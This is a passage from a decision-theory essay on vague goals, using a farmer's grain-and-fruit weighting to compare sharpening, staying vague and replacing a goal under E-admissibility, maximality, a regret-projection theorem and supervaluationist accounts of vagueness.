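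A successor that has sharpened and one that has stayed vague can act differently when something unexpected happens. Suppose the plan covers only what to plant, and after a harvest at 45° a merchant offers 1.2 tonnes of fruit for a tonne of grain. A successor that has sharpened to 45° will accept, but a vague one may refuse, because the trade is a loss according to the function at 30°.

Earlier choices can reduce this freedom. Suppose the farmer has given up a contract for 8.66 tonnes of grain and 5.1 of fruit in return for the fruit-heavy one, and then unexpectedly gets an offer of 8.66 of grain and 5 of fruit. Under an extended version of Petersen's rule, she must still refuse it, because she could have kept the first contract, which was better than this offer. Her earlier choice has settled a comparison that her goal leaves open. Petersen proves that this can't happen if the new choices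 involve only outcomes that were already available. When new outcomes do appear, he limits how many open comparisons can be settled this way, but the limit assumes that if A is comparable with B, and B with C, then A is comparable with C. The farmer's goal doesn't meet that condition, because the grain-heavy and fruit-heavy harvests are each comparable with an empty field but not with each other.

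## Whether every admissible function rejects an outside goal

Sharpening and staying vague both keep the farmer within her range of acceptable weights, whereas replacement takes her outside it. Rejecting the replacement means ranking it below some other option. Every admissible function does this, because each ranks its own successor first, but the option ranked above the replacement may differ from one function to the next.

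### Four things unanimity could mean

Let s_v be the successor that maximises an outside function v. "Every admissible function ranks the replacement lower" could mean any of the following:

- Each function ranks its own sharpening above the replacement: u(s_u) > u(s_v) for every u in U.
- Each function ranks every sharpening above the replacement: u(s_w) > u(s_v) for every u and w in U.
- Each function ranks staying vague above the replacement: u(a) > u(s_v) for every u in U, where a is a successor that picks arbitrarily.
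- One and the same option is better than the replacement on every function: there is a t in S such that u(t) > u(s_v) for every u in U.

If the farmer switches to tulips, all four claims are true. A plot full of tulips yields no grain or fruit, so it scores 0 on every function, while every sharpening scores at least 8.66 and arbitrary picking at least 9.55. When the outside goal is close to her own, some of the claims are true and others false. An outside goal at 20°, for example, values a tonne of grain at 2.75 tonnes of fruit, while her goal allows at most 1.73.

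| Function that scores | Successor at 20° (outside) | Successor at 30° | Successor at 60° | Arbitrary picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 9.85 | 10.00 | 8.66 | 9.55 |
| 45° | 9.06 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 9.89 |
| 60° | 7.66 | 8.66 | 10.00 | 9.55 |

Each function ranks its own sharpening, which scores 10, above the successor at 20°. It also ranks its own sharpening above any other outside goal that has some chance of leading to a choice the function ranks below the best.

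But the functions don't rank every sharpening above the replacement. The function at 30° gives the outside successor 9.85 and the inside successor at 60° only 8.66, so by that function, replacing the goal does less harm than sharpening it to the far end of the range. Even the grain-only goal at 0° scores 8.66 on that function, the same as the successor at 60°. No weighting of grain against fruit, however lopsided, scores below every sharpening on every function.

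The comparison with staying vague fails as well, since arbitrary picking scores only 9.55 on the function at 30°. It beats the outside successor on every function only when the outside angle is below about 12.7° or, at the other end, above about 77.3°. (A vague successor with a plan can do better. If it planned to choose whatever the function at 30° ranks first, it would beat the successor at 20° on every admissible function.)

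That plan, or sharpening to 30°, is a single option that every function ranks above the replacement. So the strongest conclusion, that the functions agree on something better, holds for the farmer's range and the goal at 20°, but self-endorsement alone doesn't establish it.

### One alternative for each function or one for all

Compare these two statements:

for every u in U, there is a t in S such that u(t) > u(s_v);

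there is a t in S such that, for every u in U, u(t) > u(s_v).

The two statements differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". In the upper statement, t can change with u, and by self-endorsement each function's own sharpening is a suitable t. In the lower one, a single t has to work for all the functions. The lower statement implies the upper one, but not the other way round, just as every lock in a street may have a key that opens it without there being one key that opens them all.

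As Pettigrew and colleagues explain, E-admissibility rejects an option when every function ranks something above it, even if no single alternative is better on all of them, while maximality requires such an alternative. The review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes a way to find the E-admissible options, which is to take the options that pass maximality and keep those that some function ranks first. The two rules disagree about the options removed in the second step.

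The careless successor that lost 5% of its harvest was such an option when the farmer could otherwise sharpen only to 30° or 60°. A coin toss between those two sharpenings provided the missing common alternative, but randomising doesn't help in some other cases.

### A goal with only two readings

Suppose the farmer's goal has exactly two acceptable readings, grain alone (0°) and fruit alone (90°). Ambiguous words are like this. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that lends money, but nothing in between. The function at 45° is now an outside goal, even though it lies between the two admissible ones.

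| Function that scores | Successor at 0° | Successor at 90° | Coin toss between them | Successor at 45° (outside) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 7.07 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 7.07 |

Each function ranks its own sharpening above the compromise, by 10 to 7.07. Yet nothing the farmer could do is better than the compromise on both functions, because the plot can't produce more than 7.07 tonnes of grain and more than 7.07 tonnes of fruit at once. Biasing the coin doesn't help either, because any bias that gives one function more than 7.07 leaves the other with less than 2.93.

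Both functions rank the outside goal's compromise above a coin toss between the two readings, by 7.07 to 5. So if a vague successor would toss that coin, every admissible function ranks replacing the goal with the outside one above leaving it vague. The same is true if the successor would pick at random from the whole edge of the plot between all grain and all fruit, since it would then average 6.37 tonnes of each crop, which is still less than 7.07. A cautious farmer who started from the coin toss, and changed her goal only when every function ranked the change as an improvement, could adopt the outside goal but neither of the sharpenings.

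When both sharpenings are available, E-admissibility rejects the compromise because neither function ranks it first. Maximality permits the compromise, and so lets the farmer replace her goal, because the function at 90° ranks it above the grain sharpening and the function at 0° ranks it above the fruit sharpening. Maximality does not let her choose between the two sharpenings by coin toss, because both functions rank the compromise above the toss.

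Against either sharpening alone, E-admissibility would permit the compromise, as it did the careless successor. (The two rules always agree on menus of two options, as Troffaes notes.)

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, accepts this result. He imagines two politicians, George and Tony, who must agree on a policy for the Iraq War. George most wants to stay the course and least wants to leave at once, while Tony has the opposite ranking. Both rank a phased withdrawal second. If their two points of view are the only permissible ones, E-admissibility forbids the phased withdrawal, although it would permit that option in a choice against either extreme alone. Levi objects to maximality because it permits the middle option however badly both men rate it, so long as neither ranks it last.

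His objection is fair when the middle option is poor, but E-admissibility is just as insensitive when the middle option is good. If richer land could yield 9.9 tonnes of each crop together, but still no more than 10 of either, the rule would reject that harvest in favour of 10 tonnes of one crop and none of the other. A farmer who finds both readings acceptable has little reason to make that choice.

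### Whether averages of readings are readings

Levi's own remedy is to enlarge the set. He argues that if two functions are permissible, every weighted average of them should be permissible too. An average never reverses a comparison on which the two functions agree, and he thinks an agent should rule out as few functions as possible. For the farmer, an equal average of the grain-only and fruit-only functions ranks harvests exactly as the function at 45° does, so on Levi's view that function was already permissible and not an outside goal.

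Even when the averages are admitted, some compromises never rank first. Give each politician's favourite policy a score of 1 and his least favourite a score of 0. Some average of the two men's views ranks the phased withdrawal first exactly when their scores for it add up to at least 1. If the scores add up to less, some coin toss between the extremes is better for both men. Levi says that the compromise fails only if both men score it below 0.5, but it also fails with scores of 0.1 and 0.6.

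Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, resist adding the averages. In their example, a patient may have an allergy, and the right treatment depends on it. One expert puts the chance of the allergy at 40% and the chance of sunshine at 20%; another puts them at 60% and 80%. Both regard the weather as irrelevant to the allergy. A third plan pays a small fee to let the weather choose the treatment. The expected utilities work out as follows:

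| Plan | First expert | Second expert | Equal average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for no allergy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Treatment for allergy | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Let the weather decide | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Each expert rates the weather plan well because he expects weather that would select his preferred treatment, but neither ranks it first. The plan comes first under the average of their probabilities only because averaging makes sunshine a sign of the allergy, raising the allergy's chance from 50% to 56%. Both experts reject that link. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore keep the two probability functions and leave out the average, so E-admissibility rejects the weather plan.

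Similarly, when the farmer averages her two readings, a tonne of grain becomes worth a tonne of fruit, an exchange rate found in neither reading. Whether the average is admissible depends on what the goal means. For "a good harvest", a weighting between two acceptable ones seems acceptable too, so the range from 30° to 60° contains no outside goal. For an ambiguous goal, the average may be a third goal that nobody would recognise as a reading of the original. The two-member set is an unusual model of vagueness but a possible one, so the step from "each function has a better alternative" to "one alternative is better on every function" needs a further premise.

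Adding averages of the two functions can change what E-admissibility permits but not what maximality permits, since an option that is better on both functions is also better on any average of them. The earlier result that the two rules agree once the farmer can choose by tossing coins therefore has a condition. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, states it for a closed, convex set, which includes the averages. With only the two readings, the rules still disagree about the compromise, whatever the odds of her coins.

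### Outside goals that lead to the same choices

Some outside goals aren't unanimously rejected, even in the weakest sense. Suppose v weights grain and fruit equally and also counts a tonne of coconuts as worth ten tonnes of grain. The farmer's goal doesn't include coconuts, so v is outside her original range. But if coconuts can't grow on her land and nobody sells them, a successor that maximises v will grow 7.07 tonnes each of grain and fruit, just like the successor at 45°. The function at 45° gives both successors its highest score, 10, so E-admissibility and maximality both permit the successor that maximises v.

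The hidden difference may instead concern risk. If v is the cube of the total harvest, (x + y)³, it ranks guaranteed harvests in the same order as the function at 45°, but it ranks gambles differently. Suppose a successor must choose between a guaranteed 7 tonnes and an even chance of 10 tonnes or 2. A successor at 45° would take the 7, because the gamble averages 6. A successor that maximises v would gamble, because 7³ is 343 and the average of 10³ and 2³ is 504.

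Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning face the same problem in reverse, because they try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which reward functions lead to the same behaviour. For one common model of an imperfect agent, which chooses better actions more often but not always, there are two ways to change the rewards without changing the behaviour. One is potential shaping, which adds reward for reaching certain situations and subtracts it for leaving them, so that the changes cancel out over time. The other moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

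That average depends on how likely each result is, so a change that makes no difference in one environment may matter in another. The coconut goal is harmless to the farmer's original goal only if her successor never meets a coconut seller. If a merchant offers a tonne of coconuts for five tonnes of grain, the successor that maximises v will accept, and the function at 45° will score the result 3.54 lower. If the farmer puts the chance of such an offer at 1%, the function at 45° ranks its own successor above the replacement, but only by 0.035, about the value of 50 kg of grain.

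## When one sharpening beats an outside goal for all

When a goal had only two admissible readings, a compromise between them could avoid unanimous rejection because no admissible function lay between them. But if every weighted average of admissible functions is also admissible, then under a few further conditions, all the admissible functions rank the same sharpening above the outside goal.

### The function with the least regret

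Let U be a closed, bounded and convex set of admissible functions. (A closed set includes its own edges.) Let v be an outside function whose choice, x_v, is best for no function in U. Let u* be the function in U that loses least from v's choice, meaning the one with the least regret R(u*,v). Then

u(x_u*) − u(x_v) ≥ R(u*,v) > 0 for every u in U.

Every admissible function gains when the goal is sharpened to u* rather than replaced by v, and it gains at least as much as u* does.

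The proof is essentially by contradiction. If some function u gained less than u*, mixing a little of u into u* would produce an admissible function with even less regret. To make this exact, we assume that u* has only one best option on the menu, and we write f(x − y) for f(x) − f(y).

1. Regret changes continuously as u changes, so it reaches a lowest value somewhere in a closed, bounded set. That gives us u*. Its regret is above zero because x_v isn't its best option.
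2. Take any other u in U and move a fraction t of the way towards it, to u_t = (1 − t)u* + tu. Since U is convex, u_t is admissible, so its regret is at least R(u*,v).
3. Let x_t be the best option for u_t. The regret of u_t is u_t(x_t − x_v). The regret of u* is at least u*(x_t − x_v), because u* scores its own best option at least as high as x_t. So u_t(x_t − x_v) ≥ u*(x_t − x_v). The two functions differ by t(u − u*), and dividing by t leaves (u − u*)(x_t − x_v) ≥ 0.
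4. Now let t shrink to zero. Then u_t approaches u*, x_t approaches x_u*, and we get (u − u*)(x_u* − x_v) ≥ 0.
5. Moving u* to the other side gives u(x_u* − x_v) ≥ u*(x_u* − x_v), and the right-hand side is R(u*,v).

If the successor will face many menus with fixed probabilities, the same proof works when x_u is the successor's whole plan and u(x_u) is the plan's expected score.

For the farmer, let v be the grain-only goal at 0°. The admissible function with the least regret is the nearest one, at 30°.

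| Function that scores | Replacement at 0° | Sharpening to 30° | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 8.66 | 10.00 | 1.34 |
| 45° | 7.07 | 9.66 | 2.59 |
| 60° | 5.00 | 8.66 | 3.66 |

The smallest gain is 1.34, the regret of the function at 30°. Sharpening to 30° also beats a replacement at 29° on every function, though barely on the one at 30°.

### Regret as a kind of distance

We can picture u* as the point of U nearest to v, or the projection of v onto the set. Imagine standing outside a field whose boundary never bends inwards, and walking to the nearest point of it. From there, the direction to any other point in the field makes an angle of at least 90° with the direction back to where you started. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from your starting point to that other point is at least the sum of the squares of the two shorter distances. Regret obeys the same inequality:

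R(u,v) ≥ R(u,u*) + R(u*,v).

This restates the theorem, since R(u,v) − R(u,u*) is what u gains from the sharpening. For the function at 60°, the inequality is 5.00 ≥ 1.34 + 1.34.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, prove this "Pythagorean inequality" for decision problems in general. They vary the probabilities and keep the losses fixed, but expected loss is linear in the probabilities, just as the farmer's scores are linear in her weights. Their proof uses a game in which a decision maker picks an act, an opponent called Nature picks a probability distribution from a given set, and loss is measured relative to a reference act. The inequality holds if the game has a saddle point, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. The converse also holds if all the regrets from the reference act are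 finite.

In the farmer's version of the game, the reference act is growing 10 tonnes of grain, and Nature picks the admissible function. It picks the one at 30°, which leaves the farmer the least to gain, and her best reply is the harvest at 30°. That harvest also has the highest guaranteed gain over the replacement, so if we scored every option by that gain, Γ-maximin would choose it.

Grünwald and Dawid also show how the inequality can fail when the set isn't convex. If the set is the surface of a sphere and regret is squared distance, the inequality holds for a reference point outside the sphere but fails for one inside. The compromise between two readings was similar to the point inside the sphere.

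Regret is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex curve at one point lies above its tangent drawn at another. Here the curve is h(u), the best score u can reach on the menu. The tangent at v gives u(x_v), the score u would get from v's choice, and the gap is R(u,v). *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) proves the inequality for smooth Bregman divergences using the same small step away from the nearest point. The blog post *Decomposing Bregman divergences* explains that proof in detail and shows that the two sides are equal when the set is a whole plane.

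Predd and colleagues use the inequality to show that a forecast that breaks the laws of probability always scores worse than some forecast that obeys them. Suppose a forecaster gives heavy rain a 95% chance and rain of any kind only 55%, and is penalized by the sum of her squared errors. The nearest consistent forecast is 75% for both.

| What happens | Penalty for 95% and 55% | Penalty for 75% and 75% |
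|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.205 | 0.125 |
| Light rain | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| No rain | 1.205 | 1.125 |

In every case, the penalty falls by at least 0.08, the squared distance between the two forecasts. This guaranteed reduction corresponds to the farmer's guaranteed gain of 1.34.

### Changing the scale of a function

The farmer's functions, as written, don't form a convex set. Averaging the functions at 30° and 60° gives each crop a weight of 0.683, which is 0.966 times its weight at 45°. We can make the set convex by scaling each function so that its two weights add up to 1.37, as they already do at 30° and 60°. The functions then lie on a straight line instead of an arc.

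Rescaling a function is legitimate because it changes none of the function's rankings. Nau (2006) also rescales in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, where he puts all the functions that represent an agent's preferences on a common scale. So the theorem requires only that some rescaling makes U closed, bounded and convex.

The size of the guaranteed gain depends on the scale. Suppose the outside goal is tulips. On the original scale, every admissible function has a regret of 10, so 30° ties for the least regret. But sharpening to 30° gains only 8.66 on the function at 60°, which is less than the theorem would guarantee if the set were convex. On the straight-line scale, the least regret is 9.66, at 45°, and sharpening to 45° gains exactly that much on every function.

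Changing the scale can also change u*. With the grain-only replacement, we can multiply the function at 30° by just over nine times as much as the function at 60°, choosing the multipliers in between to keep the set a straight line. The least regret is then at about 53°, where the successor grows 6 tonnes of grain and 8 of fruit. Measured on the original scale, this sharpening gains 0.54, 2.83 and 4.93 on the functions at 30°, 45° and 60°, so it beats the replacement on all of them, as 30° did. On the new scale the gains are all equal, because u* lies inside the line rather than at its end. The farmer therefore doesn't need to know how a unit on one function compares with a unit on another, as she would to apply Γ-maximin. With any scale that makes the set convex, she finds a sharpening that beats the replacement, though not always the same one.

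### Ties and missing edges

Step 4 of the proof assumed that u* has a single best option. Suppose the farmer can grow 10 tonnes of grain, 10 tonnes of fruit, or 4 tonnes of each, and that every weighting of the two crops is admissible, with weights that add up to 1. Under an outside goal that counts only the size of the smaller crop, the farmer would grow 4 tonnes of each. Every admissible function scores that harvest 4. The function with equal weights has the least regret, 1, but it scores the grain and the fruit equally, at 5, so it has no single best option.

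If the successor with equal weights grows the grain, the function that counts only fruit gives it 0, less than it gives the replacement. The function that counts only grain likewise gives it 0 if it grows the fruit. But if it tosses a coin, every function gives it 5, which is 1 more than it gives the replacement. In general, for each u there is some tied option that satisfies the inequality, and the minimax theorem of game theory then guarantees that a single mixture of the tied options satisfies it for every u.

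Schervish and colleagues prove the corresponding result for sets of probabilities. If the set is closed and convex and an option is best under none of its members, then some mixture of options that are each best under at least one member has higher expected utility under every member. Choosing a mixture doesn't require a coin if the menu already contains all the mixtures, as the farmer's full plot does.

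It also matters whether the range includes its endpoints. Suppose her admissible range includes every angle above 30° up to 60°, but not 30° itself, and the outside goal is at 30°. The harvest at 30° isn't best for any admissible function, but no single sharpening beats it on all of them. Sharpening to 32°, for instance, does worse than the outside goal on every function between 30° and 31°. The regrets approach zero as the angle approaches 30°, but no function has the least regret, so the proof can't begin by choosing one that does.

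In a three-option example from Schervish and colleagues, adding a single point on the boundary of a convex set of probabilities makes an option E-admissible that wasn't before. The verdict under maximality is the same with or without the point. A vague goal seems unlikely to determine whether its range includes an exact endpoint, so where the two rules disagree only for this reason, the disagreement seems to matter little.

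### Wald's theorem and the agent's own set

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem is an older result of this kind. Pettigrew and colleagues prove a version in which, if the payoffs of the available options form a convex set, an option is best for some probability function if and only if no other option is better in every state of the world. For the farmer, a harvest is best for some weighting of the crops if and only if her plot can produce no other harvest with more of both. The harvests with more of both form a convex region. If her plot can't produce any of them, a straight line separates that region from the harvests it can produce, and the line's slope gives an exchange rate at which the original harvest is best.

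Wald's theorem covers every possible weighting, so it can't rule out growing 10 tonnes of grain, which is best if only grain counts. The projection theorem covers only the weightings in U. The harvest at 30° has less grain than the replacement's harvest, but it scores higher at every exchange rate the farmer's goal allows.

This difference affects Proposition 4.10 of Pettigrew and colleagues, on the strategies that maximality permits. According to the proposition, each such strategy fits a probability function in the agent's own set. Wald's theorem doesn't show this, and it isn't always true. Suppose her set contains only 40% and 60%, and she will be offered a bet that pays £1 if a claim is true, at a price equally likely to be anything from nothing to £1. If she buys whenever the price is below 50p, her expected profit is 7.5p on the 40% function and 17.5p on the 60% function. Any strategy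 that did better on both would also do better at 50%, but no strategy does better at 50% than this one. So maximality permits it, even though 50% isn't in her set.

The proposition is correct if her set is closed and convex because, by the projection theorem, any strategy that fits no member of the set then has a better alternative. The result that maximality rules out random picking doesn't require the set to be closed or convex, since its conditions cover every probability function, including those outside the set.

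### Functions paired with different beliefs

So far, all the admissible functions have used the same probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) drops this assumption and considers two people who want to build one machine to act for both. They have different utility functions and different beliefs. They know their beliefs differ and have stopped revising them in response to each other. Critch shows that if the machine maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, there is generally another policy that both expect to be better.

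A policy avoids this problem if and only if it maximises a weighted sum of the people's expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. As the machine makes observations, such a policy gives more weight to whoever better predicted what it observed.

Suppose one reading of the farmer's goal counts only grain and is paired with a 90% chance of a wet year, while the other counts only fruit and is paired with a 10% chance. Her successor will learn the weather before planting. If the readings start with equal weights, a wet year multiplies the grain reading's weight by 0.9 and the fruit reading's by 0.1, so a tonne of grain now counts as much as nine tonnes of fruit. The successor then grows 9.94 tonnes of grain and 1.10 of fruit, and in a dry year it does the reverse. Under each reading, the expected harvest of the crop that counts is 9.06 tonnes. A successor that always gave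 the crops equal weight would grow 7.07 tonnes of each.

The common alternative still exists here, but it isn't a sharpening in the ordinary sense, because the successor has no fixed exchange rate between grain and fruit. In the general case Nau describes, averaging two pairs of beliefs and utilities usually produces a function on which the value of an outcome can depend on the state of the world, as the value of grain depends here on the weather, rather than another such pair. The set of pairs is typically not convex, and can even consist of separate pieces, but the larger set of state-dependent functions is convex, so the projection theorem applies to it. If a farmer's beliefs are as vague as her goal, the function the theorem selects may therefore not correspond to any one belief combined with any one goal.

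### Should averages count as admissible?

When probabilities are shared and precise, the case for convexity is good. As Levi pointed out, adding averages leaves all the goal's definite preferences unchanged. Nau notes that the set representing an agent's preferences is typically convex when only the utilities are vague, just as it is when only the probabilities are. The patient with a possible allergy isn't a counterexample for goals, because averaging two utility functions that share probabilities can't make one event a sign of another.

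A vague goal doesn't supply scales for the functions we average, but the scales affect only which average counts as the equal one. Whether we measure value in tonnes of grain or tonnes of fruit, the averages of the functions at 30° and 60° rank harvests in exactly the ways that the functions between 30° and 60° do.

A better objection is that averaging can destroy something that all the readings have in common. Suppose the farmer inherited an instruction to count the staple crop double, and it is unclear whether "staple" meant grain or fruit. On either reading, one crop counts for twice as much as the other, but averaging the two readings equally gives the crops the same weight and so breaks the instruction. No comparison between two harvests would reveal the mistake, because the average preserves every preference that the readings share. To exclude the average, we have to treat the admissible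 set as containing information that the agent's preferences between pairs of options leave out.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane had argued that agents with vague values as well as vague beliefs don't need a convex set, and Levi had replied in defence of convexity. In their joint paper, the four assumed that the agent's values were precise, a case in which they regarded convexity as uncontroversial.

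Convexity suits a goal like "a good harvest", which leaves an exchange rate open, better than it suits an ambiguous instruction. But even for an ambiguous goal, we can add all averages of the admissible functions to the set and apply the theorem. Either v's choice is best for one of those averages, or a single option (perhaps a mixture) beats it on every admissible function. So a goal of growing tulips is beaten on every reading, and only goals that act like compromises between the readings can avoid this. But the option that beats v may itself be the choice of an outside goal. If grain alone and fruit alone are the only readings, and v's choice is 6.72 tonnes of each crop, a harvest of 7.07 tonnes of each is better on both readings. That harvest isn't the best one on either reading, though, and no sharpening, or coin toss between sharpenings, beats v on both.

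## What agreement among precisifications proves

Even when no single option beats an outside goal on every admissible function, each function ranks some option above it. To decide whether the farmer's goal then rejects the outside goal, we need an account of how a vague goal's precise versions bear on what is true of it. Supervaluationism, a leading theory of vagueness, offers one.

### Truths that don't depend on the precise meaning

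*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) treats vagueness as a lack of meaning. The meaning of "bald" settles most cases and leaves the rest open. A precisification settles the open cases without changing the settled ones. A sentence is supertrue if it is true on every complete, admissible precisification, superfalse if it is false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate. Fine holds that truth in a vague language is supertruth.

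Fine shows that giving borderline sentences a third truth value, "indeterminate", does not let us work out the value of a longer sentence from the values of its parts. If a blob is on the border between pink and red and is also a borderline case of "small", then "the blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are all indeterminate. "The blob is pink and small" is also indeterminate, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because any precisification that makes the blob pink also makes it not red. Fine calls such links between borderline cases penumbral connections.

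"My goal is best served by a successor that maximises my goal" is true because every precisification sharpens both occurrences of "my goal" in the same way. If one becomes the function at 30°, so does the other, and self-endorsement makes the resulting sentence true. If we could sharpen the two occurrences separately, we might get "the function at 30° is best served by a successor that maximises the function at 60°", which is false.

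| The farmer's statement | At 30° | At 45° | At 60° | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My goal is best served by a successor that maximises my goal | True | True | True | Supertrue |
| My goal is best served by sharpening to 45° | False | True | False | Indeterminate |
| My goal is best served by sharpening to some angle | True | True | True | Supertrue |
| My goal is best served by the grain-only successor | False | False | False | Superfalse |

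So it is supertrue that some sharpening is best, but it is not supertrue of any particular angle that sharpening to it is best. Mahtani's *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* gives a more familiar example with the same structure, a resting heart rate. Your heart beats at slightly different rates depending on whether you are lying in a cool room or sitting in a warm one, and both count as resting. You have a resting heart rate on every way of making "resting" precise, but no exact number is your rate on all of them.

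If a vague successor would pick harvests at random, "my goal is best served by keeping it vague" is superfalse, because every function ranks its own sharpening above keeping the goal vague. The farmer would be misreading the top line of the table if she took it as advice to keep her goal vague. The phrase "a successor that maximises my goal" refers to a different successor on each function, so it doesn't identify an option she could choose.

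Reasoning through the cases doesn't give her a definite target either. The argument would be that some angle is best, that if it is 45° then 45° is definitely best, and that the same reasoning works for every other angle, so some angle must be definitely best. On Fine's account of "definitely", if "45° is best" were supertrue, it would follow that 45° was definitely best. But the conditional "if 45° is best, then it is definitely best" is not supertrue, because it is false on the function at 45°, where 45° is best but not definitely best.

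### A duty with no definite target

Suppose the farmer ought to do whatever her goal ranks first. Every admissible function ranks arbitrary picking below the best option. It is therefore supertrue that she ought not to leave her successor to pick arbitrarily, and that she ought to sharpen to some angle or make a plan that leads to the same choices as some sharpening. But there is no angle that she definitely ought to choose. Her duty concerns what her successor will do more than what goal it will have, since leaving a vague successor with a suitable plan fulfils the duty as well as leaving a sharpened one.

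It is supertrue that the farmer can do what she ought, because on every function some option open to her complies with such a duty. But no single option complies on all of them, so she can't do anything that definitely complies.

Rinard (2015) applies supervaluationism to choice with vague beliefs in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, and the proposal carries over to vague goals. An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible on none. If it is permissible on some but not others, its permissibility is indeterminate. For the farmer, replacing her goal with the one at 20° is determinately impermissible, and so is arbitrary picking. For every sharpening, it is indeterminate whether she may choose it.

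On this view, "she may sharpen to 45°" is not quite true. Mahtani discusses the same difficulty with a bet that costs 35p and pays £1 if a neighbour has a tin of sardines in her cupboard. If your confidence is 0.351 on one precisification and 0.349 on another, neither "buying the bet is rational" nor "refusing the bet is rational" is supertrue. But it seems that every decision should have at least one definitely rational option. Mahtani suggests that supervaluationists could instead call an act permissible if and only if it maximises expected utility on at least one precisification.

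That rule is E-admissibility, and it makes every sharpening definitely permissible. But it doesn't follow from the definition of supertruth, so someone who wants the stronger conclusion has to add it. On Rinard's view, the farmer still has a reason to prefer sharpening to arbitrary picking, because arbitrary picking is definitely wrong and sharpening isn't. If she has to choose something, and none of her options is definitely right, it is hard to see how her goal could rule out an option that isn't definitely wrong.

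### Choosing at random

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, develops an account of what an agent in this position might do. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine that changes people so much that it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, is still Alpha. A broker offers Alpha an investment that will make Omega rich, but Alpha would have to give up a farewell party to pay for it. Williams assigns these utilities:

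| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |

Alpha should invest on one precisification of "the same person" and refuse on another. He isn't missing information about a fact, and there are no probabilities with which to average the two. On the account that Williams develops, Alpha may do either, and he should choose at random, with the chance of each act equal to the share of precisifications on which he should do it. If there were instead a 50% chance that Omega was Alpha, he should invest, because investing would have an expected utility of 0 and refusing −40.

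Williams distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to use a randomising device. If the farmer has a random draw determine her successor's harvest, she has chosen the draw, which every function ranks below its own sharpening. If she settles on 37° for no particular reason, she has chosen sharpening to 37°, which the function at 37° ranks first. So an arbitrary choice can pass a test that a lottery fails, but this doesn't make it more productive. If she is equally likely to settle on any angle in her range, the chances of each harvest are the same as with the draw.

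The account also explains why it is tempting to deny that any particular angle is best. Suppose only whole-number angles from 30° to 60° are admissible, so there are 31 precisifications. Williams defines a sentence's degree of truth as the share of precisifications on which it is true, so "45° is best" is true to degree 1/31, or about 3%. If a farmer who followed the rule were asked whether a given angle was best, she would say no 30 times out of 31, though she would always agree that some angle was best.

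Acting at random more than once can leave an agent worse off. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to cancel the contract and return half the money, enough for a mediocre party. If Alpha accepts, he ends up with 5 or −95. Whether or not he is Omega, that is 5 less than if he had refused at the start. Williams avoids this by striking out, after each act, the precisifications that didn't recommend it. On the farmer's full plot, each harvest is best for only one function, so her first planting would strike out every other function.

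On one reading, the farmer remains as undecided as before and only keeps a record of which precisifications her actions have ruled out, so she is a vague agent following a plan. On the other, she makes up her mind, even if arbitrarily, when she is forced to act, and so she has sharpened her goal.

### Why only admissible functions count

A critic might object that self-endorsement is trivial, since functions outside the admissible set, such as the tulip one, also rank their own maximisers first. If being ranked first by some function were enough to justify a goal, the farmer could adopt any goal. Regret doesn't distinguish admissible functions from inadmissible ones either, since the functions at 0° and 30° each lose 1.34 if the successor is at the other's angle.

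The reply is that self-endorsement supplies just a ranking, and the ranking counts only if the function is an admissible precisification of the farmer's goal. The ranking from the function at 30° counts because that function is an acceptable way of spelling out "a good harvest". The tulip function also ranks the farmer's options, but its ranking has nothing to do with what she wants.

Fine draws this line on the principle that making an expression more precise extends its meaning without changing it, so whatever was already true stays true. Even a slight move outside the farmer's range violates this principle. Suppose a merchant offers her 1.75 tonnes of fruit for a tonne of grain. Every admissible function ranks this as a gain, though the gain is only 0.009 at 30°. The function at 29°, just outside the range, ranks it as a loss of 0.026. A successor at 29° would therefore refuse a trade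 that her goal definitely favours.

A precisification can preserve all of the goal's definite preferences and still be inadmissible, as the inherited instruction about the staple crop showed. "The staple crop counts double" is true on both readings, even though it is indeterminate which crop is the staple. Fine calls this a penumbral truth and requires every admissible precisification to preserve such truths. An equal average of the two readings is therefore inadmissible, because it counts neither crop double.

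To show that the farmer may sharpen to a function, we need to show both that the function is admissible and that it ranks its own successor first. Admissibility isn't enough, because an admissible function doesn't have to favour its own maximiser. In the case of the neighbour's gift, the function at 30° was still an acceptable reading of the farmer's goal, but it ranked the fruit-only successor above its own. Its authority as an acceptable reading therefore counted against sharpening to it.

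This reply takes the admissible set as given, but in practice the edge of the set may be unclear, since "admissible" is itself vague. In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) argues similarly that sets with exact boundaries are imperfect models of belief states, which are more like clouds.

### Vagueness or gaps between values

So far the functions have represented different readings of one goal. The same set could instead represent values that can't be fully compared, and then agreement and disagreement among the functions would mean something else.

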